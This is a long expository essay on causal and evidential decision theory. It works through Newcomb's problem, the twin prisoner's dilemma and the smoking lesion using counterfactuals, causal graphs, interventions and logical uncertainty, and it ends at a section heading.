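# Counterfactuals in Causal Decision Theory and the Logical Dependence That Causal Graphs Leave Out

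## The decision problems and the causal graphs used to describe them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she believes and how much she values the possible outcomes. To compare two options, she has to work out what would happen if she took each of them. She will take only one, so the comparison includes at least one act that never occurs. Philosophers use the term "counterfactual" for a claim about what would happen if things were otherwise. For example, someone who leaves her umbrella at home because carrying it would be a nuisance is relying on a counterfactual about what carrying it would be like.

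The two best-known theories of choice disagree about which claims of this kind an agent should rely on. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. The two theories usually recommend the same act. They differ when something the agent cares about is correlated with her act without being an effect of it, for instance because somebody has predicted what she will do.

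*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a deterministic decision procedure inside a deterministic environment, such as an algorithm running in a virtual world. To pick the best action, the procedure has to rank its options, so it needs some answer to what would happen if it selected each one. But it is going to select exactly one action, and at a glance the question of what would happen if it selected a different one seems to have no definite meaning.

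### Three problems

Most of the argument relies on three short cases. The oldest is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. This report uses the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). An agent stands in front of a transparent box A, which contains $1,000, and an opaque box B, which contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor with a 99% success rate in similar cases has already predicted her choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted that she would take only box B. The predictor has since left, and box B is already either full or empty.

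| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An overall success rate does not fully specify the problem, because a predictor that always filled box B would have a perfect record if everyone it met took only that box. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, therefore adds that the predictor discriminates between people who take one box and people who take both. Here, 99% accuracy means that the predictor is right 99% of the time about each group.

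The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a copy of the agent. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, two identical deterministic agents play once, each knowing that the other is identical. They cannot communicate or agree on anything beforehand. Each must cooperate or defect, and the table gives one agent's payoff.

| | Her twin cooperates | Her twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 2 | 0 |
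| She defects | 3 | 1 |

The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that this dilemma is Newcomb's problem in another form. The likeness is easy to see in a version with dollar payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares also give. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the four payoffs in the Newcomb table, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of box B.

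The smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms's work of 1980, has no predictor and no twin. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. The two go together only because an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Should she smoke? (Yudkowsky and Soares give no figure for how often people with the lesion actually smoke, so anyone who wants to calculate how strongly smoking indicates cancer has to supply one.)

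In all three cases, the act and the thing that matters most are linked, though neither causes the other. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes three senses in which two propositions can be independent. They are logically independent if every combination of their truth and falsity is possible. They are probabilistically independent, for a given person, if supposing one true leaves her confidence in the other unchanged. They are causally independent if the truth of one has no causal influence on the truth of the other. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor, the agent's choice and the prediction are causally independent and probabilistically dependent, but all four combinations of choice and prediction remain possible. The same is true of smoking and cancer. In the twins case, if the agents are identical and deterministic and face the same situation,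 one cannot cooperate while the other defects, so the description of the case rules out two of the four combinations.

### Expected utility with a gap in it

CDT and EDT evaluate acts in much the same way. Both assign each possible outcome a utility, a number representing how much the agent wants it. (Dollars serve as utilities in the cases above.) Both then score an act by the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The choice of which probabilities to use needs care.

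The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* brings this out with a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. If he is going to pass, he reasons, studying is wasted effort. If he is going to fail, studying is wasted effort too. So he had better not study. The mistake is that he treats passing as equally likely either way, when studying makes it likelier. The weights have to depend on the act, and so the formula needs a term of the form "if I did a, then o":

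EU(a) = Σ P(if a, then o) × U(o)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of the act a, the sum runs over all possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the utility of o. Yudkowsky and Soares write the formula in essentially this way, with a special symbol for "if … then" so that its meaning can differ between the rival theories.

In EDT, the term is an ordinary conditional probability, P(o | a), which is the probability of a and o together divided by the probability of a. It measures how strongly news of the act indicates the outcome. In CDT, the term is the probability that o would come about if the agent did a, counting only the act's effects. In causal graph notation, this is P(o | do(a)), where "do" means the act is set from outside.

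Both readings recommend that the student study, if passing is worth the effort, because studying is evidence of passing and also causes it. In other examples the two readings differ. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more probable on the next toss, but the first toss does not cause the second to land heads. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Conditional on her picking up the $1, she probably had a good reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. Learning what someone did lets us guess why she did it, but those guesses don't belong in an assessment of what the action would lead to.

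Causal decision theorists have spelled out their reading in several ways. In a letter of 1972 to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability of the subjunctive conditional "if she were to do a, then s would obtain", where s is a state of the world, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print in 1978. One difficulty is that such conditionals may lack a truth value. If nobody flips a coin, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads. Skyrms and Lewis avoided the difficulty by building the causal facts into the states themselves. Lewis's version considers each hypothesis K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present acts, and weights it by her confidence in it:

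EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a)

The weight on K is the same for every act, because the act does not influence which hypothesis is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the formulations recommend the same acts wherever their background assumptions hold.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph specifies what depends causally on what. It consists of variables joined by arrows, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second. Whether a cause is direct depends on the choice of variables, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. An arrow means that the influence does not run through any other variable in the graph, so adding a variable in between can turn a direct cause into an indirect one. The parents of X are the variables with arrows into X, and the variables downstream of X are those reached from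 X by following arrows forwards. No path of arrows may lead from a variable back to itself.

Yudkowsky borrows an everyday example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop these graphs. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery:

- Season → Rain
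- Season → Sprinkler
- Rain → Wet
- Sprinkler → Wet
- Wet → Slippery

The parents of Wet are Rain and Sprinkler. Only Slippery is downstream of it.

Most of the assumptions in this graph are expressed by its missing arrows. There is no arrow from Season to Wet, so the season affects whether the sidewalk is wet only through rain or the sprinkler. Someone who already knows that it isn't raining and that the sprinkler is running learns nothing more about whether the sidewalk is wet by hearing that it is July. Under the causal Markov condition, which generalizes this assumption, a variable is probabilistically independent of everything that is not downstream of it, given the values of its parents. The parents are said to "screen off" the variable from the rest.

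From this condition follows a simple formula for the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(V) = product of P(each variable | its parents)

where V stands for all the variables together. The derivation takes two steps. List the variables so that causes always come before their effects. Probability theory by itself then says that the joint probability equals the probability of the first variable, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end of the list. At each step the earlier variables include all the parents and nothing downstream, so the Markov condition allows one to strike out every earlier variable except the parents. For the sidewalk this gives:

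P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

In Yudkowsky's example, the probability that it is summer is 25%, that it is not raining in summer 80%, that the sprinkler is on in summer 30%, that the sidewalk is damp when the sprinkler is on and there is no rain 99%, and that a damp sidewalk is treacherous 80%. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 4.8% that it is summer, with no rain, the sprinkler on, and the sidewalk damp and treacherous. If each of the five variables has two values, factorising the probability distribution according to the graph reduces the numbers needed to specify it from 31 to 11.

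The condition is an assumption, and a graph that leaves out a common cause can violate it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips of paper, and sends them in sealed envelopes to Mongolia and Neptune. A helper in each place rolls a new die and adds the number in the envelope. A graph that shows only each helper's die and sum has no path between the two places, so it wrongly implies that the sums are independent. A sum of 10 in Mongolia means the envelope held at least a 4, which makes a sum of 4 on Neptune impossible. Adding the original die roll as a parent of both sums fixes the graph.

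The three decision problems have graphs of the same sort. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion has one arrow to smoking and another to cancer, and no arrow joins smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky's graph of Newcomb's problem starts from the agent's state of mind at seven in the morning. This is an example of a disposition, the physical state of the agent, such as her brain state or stored source code, that determines how she will act. One arrow runs from the disposition to the prediction, another from the prediction to the contents of box B, and a third from the disposition to her choice at eight. For the twins, Soares and Fallenstein draw only the agent's action and her opponent's action, each with an arrow to her utility. This graph shows the causal relations accurately, but under the Markov condition it implies that the two actions are independent, which identical agents' actions are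 not. The obvious remedy, which worked for the envelopes, is to add an earlier shared cause, such as the event that copied one program into two machines.

### Two calculators

Simpler machines make it easier to consider whether a shared physical cause is always enough. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, though not certain, since a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit.

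The calculators may differ in design and materials, but they run the same algorithm, a rule that leads from inputs to an output. Here the rule is addition. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, which can give different outputs on different inputs, from a computation, which is an algorithm together with particular inputs. "Addition" is an algorithm, and "6288 + 1048" is a computation with one fixed result. The distinction matters for the twins because their actions must match only if they run the same algorithm on the same inputs.

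Now suppose an observer inspects both calculators transistor by transistor before either displays anything. She knows the exact physical state of each and what sum each is about to do, but she does not know what the screens will show because she has not done the sum herself. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* calls this logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about the output of a known computation. More generally, it is uncertainty about something that logic or arithmetic already determines.

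This uncertainty behaves differently from uncertainty about dice. Once somebody has examined the envelope, learning the sum in Mongolia gives her no further information about the sum on Neptune. But even after she has completely inspected both calculators, their displays remain as tightly correlated as before. Yudkowsky illustrates this with bets on a harder calculation, 678 × 987, which a trustworthy source says is either 669186 or 669168. A person who has not worked it out might happily pay $1 for a ticket that wins $10 if the Mongolian calculator shows 669186, and $1 for a similar ticket on the Neptunian calculator showing 669168. Yet she would not pay ten cents for a ticket that wins $100 if both happen. If the displays were independent for her, with a 50% chance each, that ticket would be worth $25. Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node to the graph for the result of the computation.

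Some statisticians would object that the claim that 678 × 987 equals 669186 has no probability, because it is either true or false. Yudkowsky replies that the same is true of a die that has already landed inside a sealed envelope, and that people have to act on their ignorance in either case. If someone had to choose between a gamble she loses if the product is 669186 and a gamble she loses unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, she would sensibly take the gamble on arithmetic. Enough choices like this would show that she treats the product much as she treats a coin toss.

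The reply is persuasive as an account of how people behave, but it leaves a gap in the theory. The standard rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a reasoner who obeyed them would never be logically uncertain. Yudkowsky does not say how a reasoner who falls short of this standard should assign probabilities. An agent who is still making a decision is such a reasoner. She may know her own algorithm and inputs in full and still not know what she will choose, because she has not finished working it out.

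## How causal decision theory evaluates an act by intervening on it

To compare her options, an agent needs a hypothetical for each one, a description of how things would be if she took it. CDT constructs these hypotheticals by intervention, an operation on causal graphs that Pearl writes as do(X = x).

The idea of intervening on a variable comes from controlled experiments. People who take a vitamin may be healthier than average only because people who care about their health tend to take vitamins. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning the vitamin at random. Taking the vitamin is then no evidence that someone cares about their health, because random assignment has replaced the usual causes of taking it. To intervene on a variable is to reason as if something like random assignment had determined its value.

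### The operation step by step

To evaluate an act a, the agent does the following:

1. She finds the action node, the variable A that stands for her physical act.
2. She deletes every arrow into A.
3. She sets A to a.
4. She follows the arrows out of A and recomputes each variable downstream, putting in the new values as she goes.
5. She leaves the probabilities of all the other variables as they were.
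6. She averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, using the probabilities that result.

She repeats this for every act open to her and picks the one with the highest average.

The effect on the probabilities is easy to write down. In the factorised formula for a causal graph, each variable contributes one factor, its probability given its parents. An intervention on X removes the factor for X and keeps the others:

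P(v | do(X = x)) = product of P(each variable except X | its parents)

This holds for every complete state of affairs v in which X = x. All other states get probability 0. Statisticians call the formula the truncated factorisation. If someone turns on the sprinkler in the sidewalk example, it becomes:

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler on) × P(slippery | wet)

The missing factor is P(sprinkler | season). In that example, the probability of a summer day with no rain, the sprinkler on, and a wet and slippery sidewalk was about 4.8%. If someone turns the sprinkler on by hand, that probability becomes 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 15.8%. The probability of summer is still 25%. A passer-by who only sees the sprinkler running should usually revise the probability of summer, since sprinklers run more in some seasons than in others.

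Conditioning and intervening therefore differ only in what one divides by. To condition on X = x, one divides the probability of each state in which X = x by the overall probability of X = x, whereas to intervene, one divides by the probability of X = x given its parents in that state (assuming this is not zero). The results are the same if X has no parents or if its parents make no difference to it, but otherwise they can differ greatly.

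Yudkowsky and Soares write the decision rule for CDT in essentially this form:

CDT's choice = argmax E[U | do(A = a), observations]

"Argmax" means the act a that maximizes the quantity after it, and E[U | …] is expected utility under the stated suppositions. The rule conditions on the agent's observations in the ordinary way. EDT's rule is the same except that A = a replaces do(A = a). In CDT's hypotheticals, a correlation between the act and something else remains only if it results from the act's influence in the graph.

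### The three problems worked out

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition influences both her choice and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in box B. An evidential decision theorist conditions on each act. Taking one box is strong evidence of a full box, and taking both is strong evidence of an empty one:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

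So she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure, but this is a slip, since they give $990,000 for the same sum when they apply their own theory.) The calculation assumes that she is not already certain what she will do, because a probability conditional on an act with probability zero is undefined.

A causal decision theorist deletes the arrow from her disposition to her choice. Box B is not downstream of the choice, so the probability that it is full stays the same whichever act she considers. Call that probability p:

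- One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so she doesn't need to know p. But she can work it out because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, anyone who can follow this reasoning, including the predictor, can tell that she will take both boxes. If she puts p at 1%, she values taking both boxes at $11,000, as the evidential decision theorist does. They disagree about the value of taking one box, the act she is going to reject, which she puts at $10,000 and the evidential decision theorist puts at $990,000.

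The twins can be dealt with more quickly. If the agent conditions on cooperating, she can be sure that her twin cooperates, and she gets 2. If she conditions on defecting, she gets 1. EDT therefore recommends cooperation. In CDT, the twin's action is not downstream of her own, so she gives it a fixed probability p of being cooperative:

- Cooperate: 2p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p
- Defect: 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

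Defecting is better by 1 whether or not the graph includes the event that copied the same program into both machines, because the intervention deletes any arrow from that event to her action.

The smoking lesion needs some invented numbers. Suppose half the population has the lesion, 90% of people with it smoke, and 10% of people without it smoke. Half of the population then smokes, and 90% of smokers have the lesion. The chance of cancer is 99% with the lesion and 1% without it, so:

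- P(cancer | smokes) = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892
- P(cancer | refrains) = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108

Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. In EDT, smoking scores $1,000 + 0.108 × $1,000,000 = $109,000 and refraining scores 0.892 × $1,000,000 = $892,000, so EDT recommends refraining. In CDT, the agent deletes the arrow from the lesion to smoking, so her probability of having the lesion stays at 50% and her probability of cancer is also 50%. Smoking then scores $501,000 and refraining scores $500,000, so CDT recommends smoking.

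Most people think CDT is right about this case, and many of them also want to take one box in Newcomb's problem. But Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded in their 1978 paper that a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain from smoking. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain, renaming the variables turns Newcomb's problem into the smoking lesion. The disposition becomes the lesion, the prediction becomes the cancer, an empty box becomes death, and taking both boxes becomes smoking. Neither theory's rule depends on the variables' names, so each theory treats the two problems the same way.

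The unknown probability does not drop out in another of Gibbard and Harper's examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man knows that he has an appointment with Death at midnight and must spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo. Death is good at predicting where he will be. If q is the probability that Death is waiting in Damascus, CDT gives the man a chance of 1 − q of surviving there and q of surviving in Aleppo. But as he becomes more confident that he will choose one city, the probability that Death is waiting there rises, and the other city looks better. So CDT's verdict is stable in the three problems only because one act beats the other by the same amount whatever the hidden state is.

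### Counterfactuals and dependency hypotheses

Causal decision theorists reached these verdicts before Pearl's graphs were available. Gibbard and Harper used V for expected utility calculated from conditional probabilities and U for expected utility calculated from the probabilities of counterfactuals. They argued that U is the genuine expected utility.

On Stalnaker's account, a counterfactual is true if its second part is true in the nearest (most similar) possible world where its first part is true. The prediction came before the act and does not depend on it causally, so the nearest world in which she takes only box B has the same money in that box as the actual world. The counterfactual "if she were to take only box B, she would get $1,000,000" is therefore true exactly when the box is full, so its probability is p, and the calculation continues as before.

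This method requires a judgement about which worlds are nearest. It also requires the counterfactuals to have truth values, though counterfactuals about untossed coins may have none. A causal graph needs only arrows and probabilities. James Joyce's version of CDT falls between the two, using a procedure called imaging, which moves the probability of each world where the agent does not perform the act to nearby worlds where she does. Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, argues that in causal models without cycles, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities. In those models, then, using nearby worlds instead of a causal graph need not change the probabilities.

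Lewis's 1981 formula averages over the agent's causal hypotheses, which he called dependency hypotheses, without using counterfactual probabilities or interventions. Newcomb's problem has two such hypotheses. Under the first, she would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. Under the second, she would get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. These are the two columns of the payoff table, and weighting them by p and 1 − p gives the same figures as the intervention.

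Lewis noticed that the result can change with how one divides up the possibilities, so he allowed only dependency hypotheses, which are about causal dependence. Suppose someone instead divided the possibilities by whether the predictor was right, and gave "right" a weight of 0.99 for both acts. One-boxing would then score $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, just as in EDT. "The predictor was right" is not a dependency hypothesis, because once the prediction is fixed, the agent's act settles whether it was right.

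Lewis's approach has an advantage when the agent is unsure of the causal structure. A single graph, with its probabilities, represents one view of what causes what. Someone who doesn't know whether smoking causes cancer needs several graphs and must average over them, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Paul Weirich with combining the approaches in this way.

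The versions of CDT also disagree in some unusual cases. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern imagines a world where smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs. An oracle tells someone who would enjoy smoking that her lungs are going to blacken. On Lewis's theory she should smoke, because her fate is settled and she would enjoy it. On Howard Sobel's version she has a reason to abstain, because her chance of cancer would be higher if she smoked than if she didn't. The disagreement arises because she has evidence about an effect of a choice she hasn't made yet.

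### Backtracking

All these methods depend on a decision about what to hold fixed. In a backtracking counterfactual, we reason from the supposed act back to what must have been different beforehand, and then forward again. An example is "If she were to take only box B, she would have been the kind of person who takes one box, so the predictor would have foreseen it, and the box would be full." Lewis's theory excludes this kind of reasoning because the contents of the box do not depend causally on what she does now. Deleting the arrows into the action node of a causal graph has the same effect, because it leaves no route from the act back to the disposition.

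Terry Horgan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia lists among the advocates of one-boxing, defended the backtracking reading for Newcomb's problem in 1981. The agent is almost certain that the prediction matches her act. On the ordinary reading, considering the act she will not perform means imagining a world in which the predictor probably made a mistake. On the backtracking reading, she holds the predictor's success fixed instead of the contents of the box, so both of her hypotheticals resemble the world she believes she lives in. In one she takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and in the other she takes both and gets $1,000.

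Causal decision theorists reply that these hypotheticals show her what each act would indicate, but she wants to know what each act would achieve. A one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone on a clifftop without a parachute, who would jump only if she had one. When she considers what jumping would do to her, she should not imagine that she is wearing one.

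The cliff example is inconclusive because the person on the cliff can check whether she has a parachute, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem can't see into box B. The smoking lesion is a fairer test because the agent there doesn't know whether she has the lesion. A backtracker could say that if she were to smoke, she would probably have the lesion, so she had better not smoke. Someone who rejects this reasoning but accepts it about the boxes has to explain the difference. Horgan's argument about which worlds resemble the actual one does not explain it, since the agent would also expect a smoker to have the lesion.

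### Why a choice might count as an intervention

An experimental intervention overrides a variable's usual causes, but in Newcomb's problem the agent's disposition still influences her choice. So it is not obvious why she may reason as if the arrow from her disposition to her choice had been removed.

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek suggested that causal and evidential decision theorists had misidentified their disagreement. They distinguish conditioning on an event from conditioning on an action that brings the event about. On their proposal, both sides can use EDT's formula, with its ordinary conditional probabilities, but they disagree about whether a person who decides is intervening. Causal decision theorists believe that she is and condition on the intervention, while evidential decision theorists believe that she is not and condition on the act. As Stern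 observes in *Decision and Intervention* (2019), Glymour and Meek themselves take no stand on how agents should regard their own choices.

In this version, the intervention is an extra variable in the graph, with an arrow into the act and no arrows into itself. In the smoking case, the act now has two causes, the lesion and the intervention. The causal Markov condition implies that otherwise unconnected causes are independent, so intervening to smoke is no evidence of the lesion or of cancer. An evidential decision theorist who conditioned on interventions would smoke.

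The independence fails, however, if she has learned about something further downstream. Suppose a woman ate lunch at one restaurant and dinner at another, and then got food poisoning. If she finds out that the lunch was fine, she should suspect the dinner, even though the two kitchens are unconnected. Stern uses the same pattern against Glymour and Meek in *The Chances of Choices*. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, and so can a genetic condition with a much worse prognosis. If she intervenes to smoke, her smoking could explain the low weight, which gives her evidence that her baby does not have the condition. Conditioning on the intervention therefore gives her a reason to smoke, even though smoking does nothing to prevent the condition.

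Even without an oracle, the agent in Newcomb's problem has little reason to think that she is intervening. Stern notes that she would have to believe the predictor could not foresee her choice, and the predictor's record is evidence that it could. A two-boxer can answer that only interventions are genuine choices, and that standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. The agent should then ignore the possibility that she is not intervening. This is consistent, but CDT's advice then applies to a situation that she has good reason to think she is not in. Stern's own repair is also demanding, because it requires each option to have the same objective chance just before a genuine choice, and upbringing or personality often inclines people toward one option before they decide.

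According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Christopher Hitchcock holds that the agent should pretend, rather than believe, that her act is free of causal influence. In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2015) returns to Glymour and Meek's proposal and applies causal graphs to stranger decisions, including ones that involve crystal balls and time travellers. He also defends "causal decision metatheory", which Stern summarises as the thesis that people should use causal models to make explicit what they assume about a problem and what question they are asking about it. If so, an agent who intervenes in a graph is asking a particular question, and she can ask it without believing that her choice has no causes.

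Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, thinks that decision theory can do without the notion of an intervention. He points out that the causes of a choice may determine it completely, and a predictor may be fallible only because it has imperfect information about those causes. There is then no independent influence on the act for the agent to condition on. A robot's choices may be like this, and robots still have decisions to make. In other cases there is an independent influence, but the agent has no control over it. For example, random electrical fluctuations in her muscles might sometimes make her reach for one box, and these fluctuations count as interventions in the technical sense.

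Schwarz also develops a problem that Stern raised about agents who are unsure of the objective chances. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, an intervention and some outcome each have a 90% chance of occurring, and on the second, each has a 10% chance. The intervention and the outcome are independent on both hypotheses, and her credence in the outcome is 50%. But if she conditions on the intervention, her credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and her credence in the outcome rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If she used that figure to decide, she would be acting on a correlation that she is certain is not causal.

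Lewis's formula avoids this because the weight on each hypothesis stays the same whichever act the agent considers. Schwarz therefore recommends using causal models as the dependency hypotheses. Newcomb's problem would have two models with the same arrows, one in which the box is certainly full and one in which it is certainly empty. Within each model, the act is no longer evidence about the box, so an intervention has no correlation to remove, and two-boxing has the higher expected utility.

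These objections damage the idea that an agent should condition on a special event called an intervention, but they do less harm to Pearl's operation. As Stern notes, P(y | do(x)) can be read as a distinct kind of supposition rather than as a conditional probability. Someone who reads it that way needs no muscle twitch or uncaused choice, and she can apply the operation separately to each causal model she takes seriously and average the results with fixed weights. But she gives up Glymour and Meek's hope that both camps share a single principle of choice. She then needs a reason to prefer this kind of supposition to ordinary conditioning, which can only be the one causal decision theorists started with, that an agent should care about what her act would bring about.

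### What structural equations make explicit

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often use causal graphs as informal sketches. He replaces them with structural equations, which specify how each variable gets its value. For the smoking lesion they are:

- Lesion := f₁(e₁)
- Smoking := f₂(Lesion, e₂)
- Cancer := f₃(Lesion, Smoking, e₃)
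- Utility := f₄(Smoking, Cancer, e₄)

The sign ":=" means that causation runs from right to left. Each e stands for everything outside the model that affects its variable, and the functions can take any form. (Sjölander allows smoking to cause cancer in some people, which the usual version of the story rules out.) To intervene on smoking, one deletes the second equation and writes the chosen value into the third and fourth.

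Sjölander treats an agent as one complete setting of the e's, and a population as a probability distribution over such settings. EDT evaluates an act a by E(U | A = a), the average utility of the people who actually do a, while CDT uses E(U(a)), the average utility the whole population would have if everyone did a. Smokers do badly on EDT's measure because so many of them have the lesion. The lesion doesn't count against smoking on CDT's measure, because the same proportion of the population has it whether everyone smokes or nobody does.

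Sjölander then proposes a "personal decision theory", in which each agent maximises her own counterfactual utility instead of the population's average. If smoking suited some people and harmed others, agents who relied on the average would all do the same thing, and some would suffer for it. He says he found no clear statement in the literature that CDT was meant to be personal in this way. But Lewis's dependency hypotheses are about how the things a particular agent cares about depend on that agent's own acts, so at least one standard version of CDT seems closer to Sjölander's proposal than he allows.

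Sjölander separates beliefs from facts by adding two more variables, one for the agent's model of her situation, which may be wrong, and one for the decision theory she follows. These let him define what it means for a theory to perform well, which he thinks earlier writers left vague. He imagines a policy-maker who could set everyone's decision theory, perhaps through education, and asks which setting would give the highest average utility. He proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure if the agents' models are correct in the respects their theories require, and if a person's decision theory affects her utility only through her act.

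Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because the predictor may detect the agent's decision theory, for instance from her body language or neural activity. Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. CDT performs better only if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, here 0.001. If the predictor stayed 99% accurate whichever theory people followed, Δ would be 0.98, and the average follower of EDT would be $979,000 richer than the average follower of CDT. If people's decision theory had no effect on the prediction, the average follower of CDT would be $1,000 richer.

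A causal decision theorist can accept this result and still take both boxes. Sjölander's policy-maker intervenes on the theory people follow before the predictor makes its prediction, whereas the agent in front of the boxes intervenes on her act after it. Critics who say that her intervention cuts too many links are objecting to her choice of the act as the variable to intervene on.

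## What the intervention loses when a prediction is computed from the agent's algorithm

Critics of CDT often complain that its hypotheticals ignore the link between an act and an accurate prediction of it. This complaint treats two faults as one, though they need different fixes.

In Newcomb's problem, the usual graph links the agent's choice to the prediction, because her disposition influences both. A spectator who uses the graph to forecast games will correctly expect people who take one box to find it full. The link disappears only when the agent intervenes on her act, because the intervention cuts the causal arrow from her disposition to her choice.

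The graph that Soares and Fallenstein draw for the twins has a different defect. It lacks a variable connecting the twins' actions, so it would give bad forecasts even to a spectator who has no choice to make and no reason to intervene. If she thought each twin was equally likely to cooperate or defect, the graph would lead her to expect different choices half the time, although the twins always choose alike.

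One can tell the two faults apart by making forecasts with the graph before anyone intervenes. If the forecasts are right and the link vanishes only in the hypotheticals, the intervention has severed a cause. If the forecasts are already wrong, the graph lacks a variable. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) objects that causal reasoning "neglects non-causal logical constraints", a phrase that fits either fault.

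### A shared computation that the graph leaves out

Adding the event that copied one program into both machines would not be enough to fix the twins' graph, as Yudkowsky's calculator example shows. Under the causal Markov condition, the calculators' displays should be independent for anyone who knows all their physical causes, but someone who has examined every transistor still expects them to match.

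A simple case shows how large the remaining correlation can be. Suppose two machines are about to run the same program, which will print either C or D. An observer has examined both machines completely but hasn't worked out which letter the program will print.

Say that she gives a credence of 0.5 to the program's output being C, and that each machine independently prints the wrong letter 1% of the time. Her probabilities for the two printouts are then:

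| Printouts | If the output is C | If the output is D | Overall | If the printouts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.4901 | 0.25 |
| C and D | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| D and C | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| D and D | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.4901 | 0.25 |

Each overall figure is the average of the two figures to its left. The printouts match with probability 0.4901 + 0.4901 = 0.9802. Each machine on its own has a 50% chance of printing C, so if the printouts were independent, they would match with probability 0.5.

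If she learns that the program's output is C, the correlation disappears. Each machine then prints C with probability 0.99, and both do so with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, as independence requires. The same holds for D. The program's output screens off each printout from the other, which the physical states of the machines did not. Adding a variable for the output to the graph, with an arrow from it to each printout, restores the Markov condition.

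The machines need not have a common origin. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe working on the same sum, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. A person who saw one display could still infer what the other would show.

The argument depends on the observer's logical uncertainty. Without it, she would be uncertain only about the faults. So the Markov condition fails for the credences of a reasoner with limited computing power, but nothing in the machines themselves violates it. Yudkowsky accepts this. The new arrows describe how the observer's uncertainty about one thing bears on her uncertainty about another. He doesn't claim that a computation exists outside the machines and acts on them.

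A causal decision theorist could defend the condition by replying that it concerns physical chances, which the example does not affect. But an agent calculates expected utility from her credences, so a graph that misrepresents them will still give her wrong forecasts. A better reply is that CDT does not need the graph. Lewis's version requires only probabilities of dependency hypotheses, such as "my twin will cooperate", and it lets an agent believe that these hypotheses are correlated with her act. The missing variable is therefore a defect of some causal graphs and not of CDT as such.

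### Adding the variable without moving the intervention

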